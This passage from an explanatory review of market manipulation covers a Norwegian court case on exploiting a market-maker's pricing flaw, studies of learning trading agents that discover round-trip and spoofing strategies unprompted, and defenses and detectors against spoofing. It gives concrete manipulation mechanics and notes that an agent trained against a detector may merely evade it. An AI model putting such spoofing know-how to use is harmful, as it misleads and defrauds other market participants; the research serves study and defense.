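The scheme worked best in shares that few other people traded, and the traders usually had to finish within a few minutes, before someone else interrupted the pattern. They sometimes lost money. Prosecutors charged one trader with 42 instances of manipulation between November 2007 and March 2008 and the other with 30 between January and March 2008. Before brokerage fees, they gained 243,000 and 156,442 kroner respectively, an average of about 5,500 kroner per instance. The trades repeatedly set off alarms at the exchange, which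 halted trading in one of the shares on March 14, 2008.

In October 2010, the Oslo District Court convicted both men of market manipulation. It gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days and confiscated 165,000 and 105,000 kroner. An appeals court acquitted them in October 2011, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two on May 2, 2012.

All five judges agreed that the trades fit the wording of the ban on manipulation, because they sent misleading signals and produced artificial prices. But the majority held that the ban wasn't meant to cover everything that fits its wording. According to the English summary (Supreme Court of Norway, 2012), the majority gave weight to the traders' openness and to evidence that the market generally accepted such conduct. It saw the traders as reacting to an inefficiency. The full judgment adds that they helped to remove it,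 since Timber Hill stopped adjusting its quotes in this way. It also suggests that if a better program would cost more, a firm might reasonably choose an imperfect one and treat such losses as a cost of doing business.

The dissenting judges replied that the traders had created price movements solely to profit from them, and should have told the regulator about the flaw. They also rejected the comparison with exploiting an incompetent human trader, who would soon have noticed the losses and stopped. The program kept trading for months because nobody responsible for it noticed.

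### Learning programs that look for round trips

The two traders found the flaw by watching quotes and trades. Tsaknaki and colleagues tested whether a reinforcement-learning program could find a similar one. In their simulated market, permanent impact grew as order size to the power 0.1, so doubling an order increased its impact by only 7%. The program could trade 21 times and had to end with no shares. Its only inputs were the time, the price and its own holdings. After 500 practice runs, it had learned to buy at each of the first 20 steps and sell everything at the last.

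They compared it with a trader who knew the form of the pricing rule but had to estimate its parameters from simulated trades. The results depended on how much the price moved for other reasons:

- **High volatility**, based on Microsoft's shares: no method made a statistically significant profit in 1,000 test runs, even with full knowledge of the rule.
- **Less than a fifth of that volatility**: the learning program made a small but significant profit. On average, it earned five times as much as the other trader, who had ten times as much data.
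- **Less than an eighth**: the trader with ten times as much data earned more than twice as much as the program.

The result is weaker evidence of discovery than it seems, because the program's reward at each step encouraged it to buy. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign of that part of the reward, the program learned to sell first and buy at the end. This order also makes money under this rule, so the requirement to end with no shares may have turned a simple preference for one direction into a profitable round trip.

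In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) studied a less extreme rule over a longer period. They simulated a stock with 20,000 small traders, most of whom tended to buy after the price had risen. The price moved each day with the square root of that day's net orders and drifted back toward a fixed value. One large trader used a small neural network, which an evolutionary algorithm tuned to maximize the trader's return over 2,000 days.

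The large trader learned to repeat a cycle of about 222 days. It bought heavily for about 26 days, then bought and sold at the same time for 38 days, which pushed the price up in this model. It sold over the next 130 days, then let the price settle for 28 days. It completed about nine cycles per run and earned 37.7% on average. Buying and holding lost 33.4% because the price drifted back down. Simple rules based on recent returns also lost money.

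Zhou and colleagues conclude that square-root impact is necessary for these cycles. They base this on a simplified set of equations, in which the cycles continue without the small traders but disappear when impact is linear. They didn't retrain the large trader in a market with linear impact.

Their linear rule also moves the price much less than the square-root rule when orders are small. For net orders of 1% of normal daily volume, it moves the price a tenth as far, so the cycles may have disappeared because impact was too small rather than because it was linear. The absence of lasting cycles doesn't rule out profit either, since the trader in the square-root market made money even with too little capital to sustain cycles in the equations. The simulation shows that a learning program can profit from square-root impact, but Huberman and Stanzl's theorem remains the better reason to prefer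 a linear rule.

### When the maker learns its pricing rule

All these guarantees assume that the pricing rule is fixed. Kyle's insider takes λ as given, and Glosten and Milgrom's market maker knows how likely each kind of trader is to arrive. A real market maker has to estimate these quantities from past trades, some of which may come from an opponent who wants the estimates to be wrong.

Switching from one linear pricing rule to another can make manipulation profitable, even if each rule is safe on its own. Kyle showed that if λ falls predictably, a trader can earn unlimited profits by pushing the price away from the asset's value before the fall and trading back afterwards. Suppose a maker retrains overnight and lowers λ from $0.005 to $0.0025 per share. A trader who expects this buys 1,000 shares in small pieces in the evening, raising the price from $100 to $105 and paying $102.50 on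 average. The next day, the trader sells them for $103.75 on average, which lowers the price only to $102.50. The profit is $1,250, and it would be four times as large with twice as many shares.

An opponent can also cause the change. Suppose the maker in the numerical example of Kyle's model estimates λ by comparing past total orders with what the asset turned out to be worth. The insider adds random purchases and sales to its usual orders, with a standard deviation of about 1,400 shares per round. Total orders are now less informative about the value, and the maker's estimate of λ halves to $0.0025.

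The random trades cost the insider an average of $10,000 per round, because each one moves the price against it. Once the maker adopts the new λ, the insider can trade twice as much on its information, and its average profit rises from $5,000 to $10,000 per round. The maker, which used to break even, loses $7,500 per round. The insider comes out ahead if the maker keeps the bad estimate for more than twice as many rounds as the insider spent making random trades.

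A maker could limit this damage by retraining often on recent data, but λ would then change more often, giving traders who could predict the changes more chances to exploit them. An opponent could also mislead the maker much more cheaply if the maker learned from orders that the opponent could cancel before they executed.

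## Spoofing traders who learn from the order book

A pricing rule like Kyle's charges for every share that changes hands, so it gives no protection against an order that never executes. In the earlier order book, the best bid was $1.50 and the best ask was $1.53. A spoofer that wants to sell one unit could sell right away for $1.50. Instead, it offers the unit at $1.52 and places a false order to buy 200 units at $1.49. Other traders now see far more demand than supply, and one of them, expecting the price to rise, pays $1.52. The spoofer then cancels the false order, having earned 2 cents more than it would have by selling right away.

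The false order was behind the bids at $1.50 and never traded. If the other traders had relied only on their own information, it would not have changed their behavior. An order like this can move prices only if somebody learns from the book. Traders could therefore defeat spoofing by ignoring the book, but they would also lose the information in genuine orders.

### Two kinds of simulated trader

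*Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang and Wellman, 2017) simulated a market for one asset to measure both effects. Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) extended the work in a longer paper of the same title. The market has 28 or 65 ordinary traders and runs for 10,000 time steps, and the asset's value fluctuates around 100,000. Each trader returns to the market about every 200 steps, receives an imprecise estimate of the value, and tries to buy or sell one unit. Traders also have private reasons to want more or less of the asset, so trade can benefit both sides.

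Some of the traders are zero-intelligence traders, which subtract a random profit margin from what the asset is worth to them and bid the result. If a unit is worth 100,300 to such a trader and its margin is between 0 and 500, it bids between 99,800 and 100,300. Some versions accept the best existing offer if it is good enough, but none infer anything from the rest of the order book.

Belief-learning traders use recent orders to estimate how likely each possible bid is to succeed. For a bid at price P, the estimate is

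f(P) = S / (S + F).

S is the number of recent bids at or below P that led to a trade, plus the number of recent asks at or below P. F is the number of bids at or above P that failed. The longer a bid waits without trading, the more it counts as a failure, up to a limit. The trader then chooses the bid with the highest expected gain, which is f(P) times the difference between the trader's valuation and P.

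In the following example, a unit is worth 110 to the trader, the best bid is 100, and the spoofer bids for 200 units at 99.

| Possible bid | S | F | Chance of success | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99, without the false order | 6 | 4 | 60% | 6.6 |
| 99, with the false order | 6 | 204 | 3% | 0.3 |
| 101, with or without it | 7 | 3 | 70% | 6.3 |

The trader bids 99 without the false order but 101 with it, because the false order makes it seem that bids for 200 units at 99 went unfilled.

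The simulated spoofer works the same way. From step 1,000 on, it keeps a bid for 200 units one price step below the best bid and moves it instantly whenever the best bid changes. No one can trade with this order, which gives the spoofer an advantage real spoofers don't have.

Wang and Wellman ran each market with and without the spoofer, keeping everything else the same. The spoofer raised prices in every market that had belief-learning traders, but the average rise was at most about 40, or 0.04% of the asset's value. The rise was larger with 28 traders than with 65. It tended to grow over time when most traders were belief learners, because they took one another's higher bids as confirmation.

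With 28 traders, the belief learners together lost an average of 184 per run, about 1% of the total gains from trade. The zero-intelligence traders gained 19, mostly by selling at the higher prices. The spoofer gained little from spoofing. A strategy of buying one unit cheaply and selling it later earned 206.1 with spoofing and 201.8 without it.

### Do traders stop reading the book?

Traders who lose money this way might switch to ignoring the book. To find out, Wang and colleagues used empirical game-theoretic analysis, a method for finding approximate equilibria in games that are too complicated to solve on paper. It works as follows:

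1. List the strategies that traders may use. This list had seven zero-intelligence strategies with different margins and four belief-learning strategies with different memory lengths.
2. Assign a strategy to each trader, simulate the market thousands of times, and average what each strategy earns.
3. Shrink the game. With 11 strategies, 28 traders can divide themselves in about 473 million ways, while four players can do so in only 1,001. To estimate what a strategy earns in the four-player game, simulate one trader who uses it and split the other 27 equally among the other three players' strategies.
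4. Start with markets where everyone uses the same strategy, and test whether a single trader would earn more with another. If so, add that strategy and calculate the equilibrium of the larger game.
5. Repeat until no trader can gain by switching to any strategy on the list.

The result is usually a mixture of strategies, such as each trader using belief learning with 88% probability. This result is provisional because a strategy not on the list might do better.

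Wang and colleagues applied the method to 18 markets, which differed in the number of traders, how much the asset's value changed, and how precise the traders' own estimates were. The table shows six of them. Surplus is the traders' total gain from trade. Where a cell has several figures, they come from different equilibria.

| Traders | Changes in value | Own estimates | Learn from the book, no spoofer | Learn from the book, spoofer | Surplus, no spoofer | Surplus, spoofer |
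|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Small | Precise | 88% or 98% | 78% | 18,198 or 18,246 | 18,076 |
| 28 | Small | Very poor | 100% | 87% | 18,265 | 18,125 |
| 28 | Medium | Precise | 58% or 0% | 0% | 17,947 or 16,693 | 16,774 |
| 65 | Small | Precise | 71% to 95% | 70% | 43,010 to 43,157 | 42,868 or 42,993 |
| 65 | Large | Precise | 37% | 29% or 0% | 42,455 | 41,815 or 39,502 |
| 65 | Large | Fair | 32% or 37% | 0% | 42,144 or 42,383 | 40,091 |

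Without a spoofer, some traders learned from the order book in 16 of the 18 markets. With a spoofer, some still did in 14, though usually fewer, so spoofing didn't eliminate the traders it deceives.

Where learning survived, spoofing usually reduced the traders' surplus by less than 1%. Where spoofing drove out learning altogether, the losses were much larger, about 5% in the last row of the table. In simulations of the first market in the table where nobody could learn from the book, surplus was 16,929, about 7% lower than with learning and no spoofer. So these traders as a group did much better reading a spoofed book than not reading it. Part of the difference probably arises because the traders who ignored the book demanded larger margins, which prevents some worthwhile trades.

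The few exceptions had 65 traders, small changes in value and very poor private estimates. In these markets, the traders' combined surplus was up to 0.9% higher when nobody could learn from the book, but individual traders still gained by learning when they had the choice.

### Why spoofing can work on traders who expect it

The belief-learning traders never suspect that an order is false. Williams and Skrzypacz (2021) show in *Spoofing in Equilibrium* that spoofing can survive even among more sophisticated traders who all know how common it is.

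Their model adds cancellation to that of Glosten and Milgrom. In the earlier example, the asset was worth $90 or $110, one trader in five knew which, and a trader who wanted to buy paid $102. Suppose the trader first places an order to sell, cancels it, and then buys. The market maker can't tell which of two things has happened:

- Two different people arrived, and the first canceled for an honest reason, such as a client changing its mind. One order to sell and one to buy offset each other, so the asset's expected value is $100.
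- One spoofer sent both orders. The false sale means nothing, and the purchase raises the expected value to $102, as any purchase would.

If a third of such sequences come from spoofers, the maker breaks even by asking $100.67. The spoofer saves $1.33 compared with buying directly, even though the maker has correctly estimated how much spoofing there is.

As spoofing becomes more common, the ask moves closer to $102 and the saving shrinks. In equilibrium, traders take up spoofing until the saving equals the expected penalty. Some saving remains as long as some traders cancel honestly, because otherwise the maker could disregard canceled orders. Honest traders who cancel often therefore make spoofing more profitable for others.

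Williams and Skrzypacz also prove that spoofing widens spreads and makes prices less accurate and more volatile. In one numerical example, the average spread is about 10% wider than it would be without spoofing. But their spoofer can always cancel the false order in time, and spoofing would be less profitable if that order sometimes executed.

### Algorithms that learn to spoof

A trading program may start spoofing without being told to. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) studied this in a simulated stock market with 500 zero-intelligence traders, 500 value traders who compared the price with their own estimate of what the stock was worth, and 10 fast programs that predicted short-term price changes from the balance of orders in the book.

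Byrd first added a scripted spoofer and simulated 1,160 market days with various settings, including 200 days on which the spoofer placed no false orders. On average, the book readers lost from spoofing and the other two groups gained. Byrd suggests that the book readers had been profiting at the other traders' expense and could no longer do so.

A reinforcement-learning agent then replaced the scripted spoofer. It could buy at the market price, bid slightly below it, cancel its orders, sell its shares, or wait. Its reward was its trading profit minus a small fee for each request to the exchange. After ten days of practice, it had learned to place large bids, wait for the price to rise, sell, and cancel the bids. With bids for 1,500 shares, it earned about $121,000 a day, more than the scripted spoofer's $89,000. A version that couldn't cancel orders earned only $405.

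Byrd next tried to train an agent not to spoof. This required a detector, a neural network that reads an agent's last 20 actions and outputs a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means it is certain that they are spoofing. It had learned from the scripted spoofer's actions. Byrd used it in two ways:

- **Changing the reward.** The agent's reward for a profitable sale is multiplied by 1 minus the detector's output. If the output is 0.8, a profit of $100 counts as $20.
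- **Changing the choice of action.** Before each move, the detector checks what the agent's recent history would look like after each possible action. The agent's estimate of the action's long-term reward is then multiplied by 1 minus the output, which makes it less likely to choose actions that look like spoofing.

The table shows average daily profits in dollars. The unrestricted agent here used bids for 2,500 shares.

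| Agent | Agent's profit | Each of the nine slower book readers | Fastest book reader | Each value trader | Each zero-intelligence trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot cancel orders | 405 | −1,776 | 2,123 | −32 | 59 |
| Unrestricted | 61,764 | −756,587 | −214,718 | 3,413 | 10,510 |
| Changed reward | 19,987 | −86,130 | −10,882 | 263 | 1,268 |
| Changed choice of action | 21,871 | −83,964 | −12,070 | 227 | 1,263 |

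With the unrestricted agent, the ten book readers together lost about $7 million a day. The agent received less than 1% of this, and nearly all the rest went to the 1,000 traders who ignored the book. The losses were so large partly because the book readers followed a fixed rule and kept trading when a real firm would probably have stopped.

Both training methods reduced the detector's average output from 0.755 to less than 0.08 and cut the book readers' losses by 89%. They also ended the unrestricted agent's rare but very large losses, which Byrd thinks occurred when false orders executed by accident.

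This is weaker evidence of success than it seems, because the detector that scored the agent had also guided its training. An agent could score well by finding a form of spoofing that the detector doesn't recognize, and Byrd acknowledges that the method can only prevent behavior the detector recognizes. The book readers still lost about $770,000 a day, about 55 times as much as they did with the agent that couldn't cancel orders, so the trained agents may still have been misleading them in some way.

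### When manipulation is the best strategy

Byrd's agent learned to spoof in one simulated market. In *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) derive conditions under which any algorithm that finds the most rewarding strategy will manipulate the order book.

In the model, a market maker's algorithm takes as input its current holdings and whether the order book is buy-heavy, sell-heavy or neutral. The book is buy-heavy if the quantity at the best bid is more than twice the quantity at the best ask. The algorithm can place a small or large order at the best bid or ask, trade immediately at the market price, or do nothing. It earns half the spread when one of its waiting orders executes, pays half the spread to trade immediately, and incurs a penalty that grows with the square of its holdings.

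Real traders respond to the balance between buy and sell orders in the book. In Apple's order book on Nasdaq in April 2023, immediate purchases arrived about nine times as often when the book was buy-heavy as when it was sell-heavy. A sell order at the best ask executed within one second 19% of the time in a buy-heavy book, 13% in a neutral one and 10% in a sell-heavy one.

Suppose the algorithm holds shares that it has to sell. It can place a large buy order first. If this executes, the algorithm earns half the spread but has more shares to sell. If it doesn't, the order makes the book buy-heavy, so the algorithm's next sell order is more likely to execute. No single action is manipulative, and nobody has instructed the algorithm to combine them.

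Cartea and colleagues prove that the best strategy includes this manipulative sequence for a range of penalties on holdings if two conditions hold. A sell order must be more likely to execute than a buy order when the book is buy-heavy, and less likely when it is sell-heavy. Both conditions held for Apple, Amazon and Intel, whether the algorithm acted every 0.5, 1 or 5 seconds.

A market-making algorithm sells immediately instead of manipulating these stocks if the penalty on holdings is high enough, so the theorem doesn't imply that every such algorithm will manipulate them. García Arenas (2025), in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, finds that an algorithm manipulates more often as it becomes more tolerant of the risk of holding shares. A tolerant algorithm may even prefer the large order to execute. García Arenas reserves the term spoofing for cases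 where the algorithm would prefer the order not to execute.

The basic model makes manipulation look safer than it is, because a large order that executes adds only one unit to the algorithm's holdings. García Arenas finds that manipulation can still arise when more than one such order executes. A more serious limitation is that the other traders keep responding to the book as they did in April 2023. If many algorithms manipulated the book, its balance would become less informative and traders should respond to it less. In Williams and Skrzypacz's model, this weaker response reduces the incentive to spoof but doesn't remove it.

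Cartea and colleagues also simulated two market makers that learned while trading with each other. They learned to avoid placing large opposing orders that would cancel each other out. In one case, both began with four units of Amazon stock to sell. One manipulated the book about 15 times in 50 trading intervals. The other did so only about once and benefited from its rival's false orders instead.

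### Liquidity

If the spread in Cartea and colleagues' model shrinks to zero, the algorithm never manipulates the book, because it can trade immediately at no cost. This suggests that spoofing is less attractive in liquid markets, where trading is fast and cheap.

In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, Gu, Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a market maker to a market like Wang and Wellman's, with 12 zero-intelligence and 12 belief-learning traders. They varied the distance between the maker's best bid and ask and the gaps between its other orders to create nine levels of liquidity. The spoofer returned to the market only about every 50 steps, so its false orders sometimes executed.

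The study compared three spoofers, which differed in how they priced the unit they really wanted to sell. The first always asked for 1 more than its estimate of the asset's value, the second used the best fixed markup for each market, and the third used reinforcement learning to choose a markup. The last two earned much more in illiquid markets than in liquid ones. The best fixed markup was 10 in the most liquid market and 140 in the least liquid.

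Gu and colleagues explain how the market maker limits the damage. Belief-learning traders see its asks close to the asset's value and learn that they don't have to bid much higher to find a seller. The maker also competes with the spoofer, since a trader misled into bidding more will buy from the maker first if the maker's ask is lower.

The spoofer that always added 1 benefited the belief-learning traders in the more liquid markets, because they gained more from its cheap units than they lost by bidding too much. Returning every 50 steps rather than about every 170 raised the spoofer's profit by 35% in the most liquid market and by 13% in the least liquid.

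Williams and Skrzypacz predict that spoofing is most common at intermediate levels of liquidity. In their model, a market becomes less liquid as the share of informed traders rises. If few traders are informed, orders hardly move the price, so a false order achieves little. If nearly all are informed, they all trade in the same direction, so a trader who switches from selling to buying is obviously a spoofer.

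The apparent conflict with Gu and colleagues' results comes from the peak in their formula, which occurs only when at least 58% of traders are informed. Below that share, both papers predict more spoofing as liquidity falls. The simulation's 12 belief-learning traders also never become suspicious, so nothing in it could reduce spoofing in the least liquid markets.

### Hiding part of the order book

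An exchange could make spoofing harder by showing traders less of the book. Wang and colleagues tested a rule that hides the best one, two or four prices on each side, while still publishing every trade. A spoofer who wants others to see its order then has to place it further from the best price, where the order has less influence.

They simulated three markets with 64 ordinary traders and one trader who could choose whether to spoof, and again looked for equilibria. The table shows the ordinary traders' surplus, using the midpoint of each estimated range. The true averages could be about 100 to 175 higher or lower.

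| Prices hidden on each side | Small changes in value, very poor estimates | Medium changes, fair estimates | Large changes, precise estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, spoofing not allowed | 42,225 | 42,089 | 41,700 to 41,869 |
| None | 41,793 | 41,753 or 41,777 | 41,710 |
| One | 41,948 | 41,890 to 42,033 | 41,192 or 41,593 |
| Two | 41,894 | 41,823 | 41,211 |
| Four | 41,664 or 41,672 | 38,917 or 41,769 | 39,680 or 39,681 |

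The trader that could spoof always did when the full book was visible. Hiding one price stopped the spoofing completely in the first market and in three of the four equilibria found in the second. The ordinary traders gained at most 0.7%, which is not much more than the uncertainty in the estimates.

In the third market, hiding prices did more harm than good. The asset's value changed so quickly that a hidden order was often out of date by the time traders could see it. When the exchange hid four prices, no trader learned from the book or spoofed, but surplus was about 5% lower than with spoofing and a fully visible book.

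A spoofer could try to reveal the hidden prices by placing small orders inside the visible spread. Wang and colleagues found that this took several attempts per time step and that some of the small orders executed. They had difficulty finding a version that was reliably profitable.

### Call auctions and binding orders

Another option is to replace continuous trading with periodic call auctions. The exchange collects orders for a while, perhaps a second, and then executes all compatible orders at a single price. How well this prevents spoofing depends on the details:

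- If the exchange keeps orders secret until the auction, a spoofer has nobody to show a false order to.
- If it publishes orders but doesn't allow traders to cancel them, a false order can still mislead people, but it may execute.
- If it publishes orders and lets traders cancel them until the last moment, a spoofer can still mislead the others and withdraw in time.

Secret orders would leave belief-learning traders with only the prices of past auctions to learn from. Binding orders would stop honest traders from reacting to news. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that traders cancel 95% of limit orders on Nasdaq and that the median order lasts less than a second. A rule that made orders binding for one second would therefore affect more than half of them. Everyone would also have to wait for the next auction. The losses in the table above don't measure these drawbacks, because trading in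 those simulations is continuous.

Some economists have proposed charging a fee for cancellations instead. Critics reply that this would discourage market makers, who have to update their quotes often, and could slow the recovery from a crash.

### Which orders to learn from

A trader can also protect itself by choosing which orders to learn from. Ignoring the whole book was usually a bad choice in Wang and colleagues' markets, but it would have helped the nine slower book readers in Byrd's simulation, who lost money even when the agent couldn't spoof. So whether a trader should read the book depends on what it can gain by doing so when nobody is spoofing.

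Ignoring only part of the order book can work better than ignoring all of it. Wang and colleagues let belief-learning traders ignore orders at one price level on each side. Ignoring the best bid and ask cost them the most, while ignoring the second or third level made little difference. The spoofer gained most by placing its order just behind the best bid, at a level traders could ignore without losing much.

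When this option was available, about as many traders learned from the book as before, and spoofing no longer significantly reduced their surplus. A spoofer could respond by moving its order further back, but the order then affected prices less.

The spoofer could also place the false order at the best bid, which these traders still read. Such an order is among the first to execute when someone sells, so the spoofer could end up owning 200 units it didn't want. A learner can make itself more expensive to mislead by giving more weight to trades and the best quotes than to orders further back.

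Wang and colleagues also let traders bid slightly more, or ask slightly less, than they would have based on their estimates alone. This increased profits with and without spoofing but gave no particular protection against it. Traders who also ignored one level of the order book got both higher profits and protection against spoofing.

Wang and Wellman also suggest giving recent orders more weight when estimating the chance of a trade. They report that this seemed to make belief-learning traders less vulnerable in early tests. But a spoofer that knows how a trader weights orders can adjust the timing of its own orders as well as their price. Most of the spoofers in these simulations followed a fixed script, so these defenses would still need tests against spoofers that learn in response.

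## Detecting spoofing when spoofers adapt

Besides limiting the harm from false orders, one can try to detect them, so that a trading program could ignore them, an exchange could discipline the trader, or a prosecutor could bring charges. Detection is difficult because a false order looks much like an honest one that its owner canceled.

Suppose two traders each bid for 200 units at $1.49 and cancel half a second later. The first wanted the units but canceled because a related price fell. The second never wanted them, and canceled because someone had just bought the unit it was selling at $1.52. The exchange records the same price, quantity and times for both bids. The sale doesn't identify the spoofer either, because an honest market maker has orders on both sides and often sells a unit shortly before it cancels a bid.

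### What US law bans

Congress banned spoofing on US futures exchanges in 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act, which defines it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ...". The definition depends on intent because placing and canceling orders is legal and ordinary. A ban on all cancellations would stop market makers from updating their quotes.

Prosecutors can sometimes prove intent from the way a trader's program works. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), a federal appeals court opinion, describes a futures trader whose programs placed a small order at the price he wanted and much larger orders on the other side of the market. The programs canceled the large orders after a set number of milliseconds, or as soon as one of them began to execute or the small order was filled. A full cycle of buying and selling took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia repeated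 the cycle tens of thousands of times over about ten weeks in 2011 and earned $1.4 million.

The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for the programs to act "like a decoy", and trading records supported this. On one exchange, Coscia traded on 0.5% of his 24,814 large orders and about 52% of his 6,782 small orders. An exchange official testified that traders normally use orders of roughly one size and cancel them at a single rate. A jury convicted Coscia, he was sentenced to three years in prison, and the appeals court upheld the conviction and sentence.

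This evidence depended on knowing which orders were Coscia's and on hearing from his programmer. Researchers who build detectors usually can't do either. They also have few confirmed cases of spoofing to learn from, and can't assume that every other order is honest.

### Recognizing known patterns

The simplest detectors apply fixed rules. Fabre and Challet cite work by Lee and colleagues that used preset thresholds for the size of an order and for what the trader did before and after placing it. An investigator can easily explain such a rule, but someone has to choose the thresholds, and those chosen for one market may not suit another.

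A learned classifier finds its own rule from examples. Lin and Yang (2025), in *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning*, got around the shortage of confirmed cases by creating artificial ones. They took Nasdaq order books for Cisco, Tesla and Intel from January 2, 2015, when nobody had reported manipulation, and inserted spoofing across the five best prices. Their detector works in two stages:

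1. Neural networks compress each sequence of 25 market events into a short list of numbers. The training method, called contrastive learning, rewards them for giving similar lists to two manipulated sequences or two normal ones, and different lists to a manipulated and a normal one.
2. A separate program learns what the lists for normal trading look like and flags any that are too different.

Only 388 of the 1.24 million orders in the training data were manipulated, so Lin and Yang showed the networks these examples more often. Without this step, the contrastive training failed.

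The best version found 95% of the manipulated orders in the test data, and 40% of its alarms were correct. Without contrastive learning or the separate network for reading the order book, the same type of network found 73%, and 24% of its alarms were correct.

In the test data, 5% of orders were manipulated, which is probably far more than in a real market. The figures imply that the detector flagged about 7.5% of honest orders. If its error rates stayed the same, its alarms per million orders would depend on how common manipulation was:

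| Share of orders that are manipulated | Correct alarms | False alarms | False alarms per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47,600 | 71,000 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 9,520 | 74,000 | 8 |
| 0.1% | 952 | 75,000 | 79 |

Lin and Yang chose to treat a missed case as much worse than a false alarm. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more manipulation.

The artificial cases are a more serious limitation. They all followed one template, which assumed that other traders responded as the spoofer hoped. The test therefore measures how well the detector recognizes that template. Any real spoofing that went unreported that day would count as normal trading.

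### Calculating when a false order would pay

In *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading*, Tao, Day and colleagues start from the spoofer's costs rather than from examples. In a simple case based on theirs, a trader wants to buy two units, and sellers offer one at $10 and one at $11. All prices are about to rise or fall by $1, with equal probability. Buying now costs $21, and waiting costs $21 on average.

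Suppose a false order to sell one unit reduces the probability of a rise to 40%. Waiting then costs only $20.60 on average. But if someone accepts the false order, the trader has to buy the unit back at a loss of $1. Spoofing therefore pays only if the false order has less than a 40% chance of executing.

The full model covers a book with many price levels and the same quantity offered at each. A trader who wants to buy gains nothing from a false sell order if the following holds at every level:

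2ρμ·i(1 − i)·w ≤ Qρ + ν

The left side measures the benefit of the first false unit:

- ρ is the quantity the trader wants to buy, divided by the quantity offered at each price.
- μ is how many price steps the market moves on average when the book is completely one-sided.
- i is the share of the orders in the book that are bids, after weighting each price level by its influence on the price.
- w is the weight of the level with the false order.

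The right side measures the risk. Q is the probability that the false order executes, and ν is the average number of price steps that trading moves past the order's price, counted as zero when the order doesn't execute.

With ρ = 1, μ = 0.4, i = 0.5 and w = 0.2, the left side is 0.04. Suppose that when the false order executes, trading goes an average of 1.5 steps past it. The right side is then 0.05 if Q is 2%, which makes spoofing unprofitable, but only 0.025 if Q is 1%, which makes it profitable. The left side is largest when i is 0.5, so the incentive to spoof is strongest when the book is balanced.

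Tao and colleagues used the model to monitor ten Toronto stocks during one week in June 2017. A spoofer's false orders should be in the book just before its real purchase and gone soon afterwards, so the monitoring program compared the balance of the book before and after each of the last 100 or so market orders. It then checked whether the "before" figures, given the "after" figures, were closer to the stock's usual pattern or to the pattern the model predicts for a spoofer.

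For most stocks, the recent figures rarely or never came closer to the spoofing pattern. They often did for TD, a heavily traded stock. But TD's price responded only weakly to the balance of the order book, so the formula implied that spoofing would have been unprofitable most of the time. After Tao and colleagues excluded those periods, only one significant alarm remained.

The profitability condition removed nearly all the alarms for the stock that had the most. Nobody knows whether those alarms were false, because the data contain no confirmed cases of spoofing or confirmed honest periods. The method also treats each stock's long-run behavior as honest, so it could miss a spoofer who was always active. The model assumes that other traders never suspect a false order, unlike the traders in Williams and Skrzypacz's model.

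### Estimating the effect of each order

Fabre and Challet's method estimates whether each order that arrived could have made spoofing profitable, without assuming that a spoofer chooses the best possible order.

They trained a small neural network on orders for bitcoin and ether from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. Its inputs are the spread and 30 measures of recent orders, which give different weights to an order's age and its distance from the midpoint. Its output is a probability distribution for the change in the midpoint over the next second. For each new order, the detector does the following:

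1. It predicts the price change with the order in the book and again as if the order had never arrived.
2. It imagines a trader with $100 of the asset to sell, or to buy if the new order is an offer to sell. It calculates the trader's expected cost in both cases, including fees and the loss if the large order executes.
3. It flags the order if the trader would have been better off with it in the book.

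This takes less than 100 microseconds per order, so an exchange could run it on live data. Fabre and Challet applied it to 88 million orders from four days, which is how they arrived at the earlier figure of 31% for large orders. About 8.6 million orders were large, meaning worth at least $4,500. The flagged orders differed from the other large orders on average:

| | Flagged large orders | Other large orders |
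|---|---|---|
| Size | $25,291 | $15,980 |
| Distance from the best price | 0.075% | 0.041% |
| Price change in the expected direction over the next second | 0.0015% | 0.0005% |

Fabre and Challet also found bursts of flagged orders with similar round sizes, which suggests that each burst came from a single trader. They conclude that these differences support their method. But the detector flags orders that it predicts will move the price, so larger price changes after those orders are evidence that it predicts prices well, not that the orders were spoofs. Honest market makers also place several orders at once, and the data don't identify traders.

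### When manipulators respond to the detector

A pattern detector is trained on manipulation that people have already noticed or imagined. Once an exchange acts on its alarms, the manipulators it catches have a reason to stop or change tactics, while those it misses can carry on. The detector then faces different behavior, so its accuracy on old cases is no longer a good guide to its accuracy on new ones. In *Market Manipulation*, Wang and Wellman (2020) showed in simulations that manipulators can adapt to resemble normal traders, and proposed using the adapted examples to train more robust detectors.

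Detectors based on profitability are harder to escape. A manipulator may be able to change how its orders look, but those orders still have to influence other traders and make a profit. If avoiding the detector makes manipulation unprofitable, the detector has worked even if it catches no one.

This protection depends on an accurate estimate of profit, however. Fabre and Challet's network learned from three days of orders how prices respond. If traders become more suspicious of large orders, its estimates will be out of date. Detection also requires knowing which asset the manipulator profits from. Fabre and Challet found that large bitcoin orders affect the network's forecasts for ether, and gave a formula for the profit from spoofing one asset to trade the other. They didn't use it for detection because their data don't link orders to traders.

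The main drawback is false alarms. The detector raised about 2.7 million alarms on large orders in four days, or nearly eight per second. If 1% of large orders were spoofs and the detector caught all of them, only one alarm in 31 would be correct. A better neural network wouldn't solve this problem. The calculation can identify orders that could mislead the market but not why traders placed them, and an honest order of the same size, at the same price and time, would have the same effect on other traders.

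How much false alarms matter depends on who receives them. An exchange can use alarms to decide which accounts to examine, and then look for evidence like the cancellation rates in the Coscia case. A trading program can give flagged orders less weight without accusing anyone. But it would lose useful information, because prices moved three times as much after flagged orders as after other large orders.

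### Manipulation without false orders

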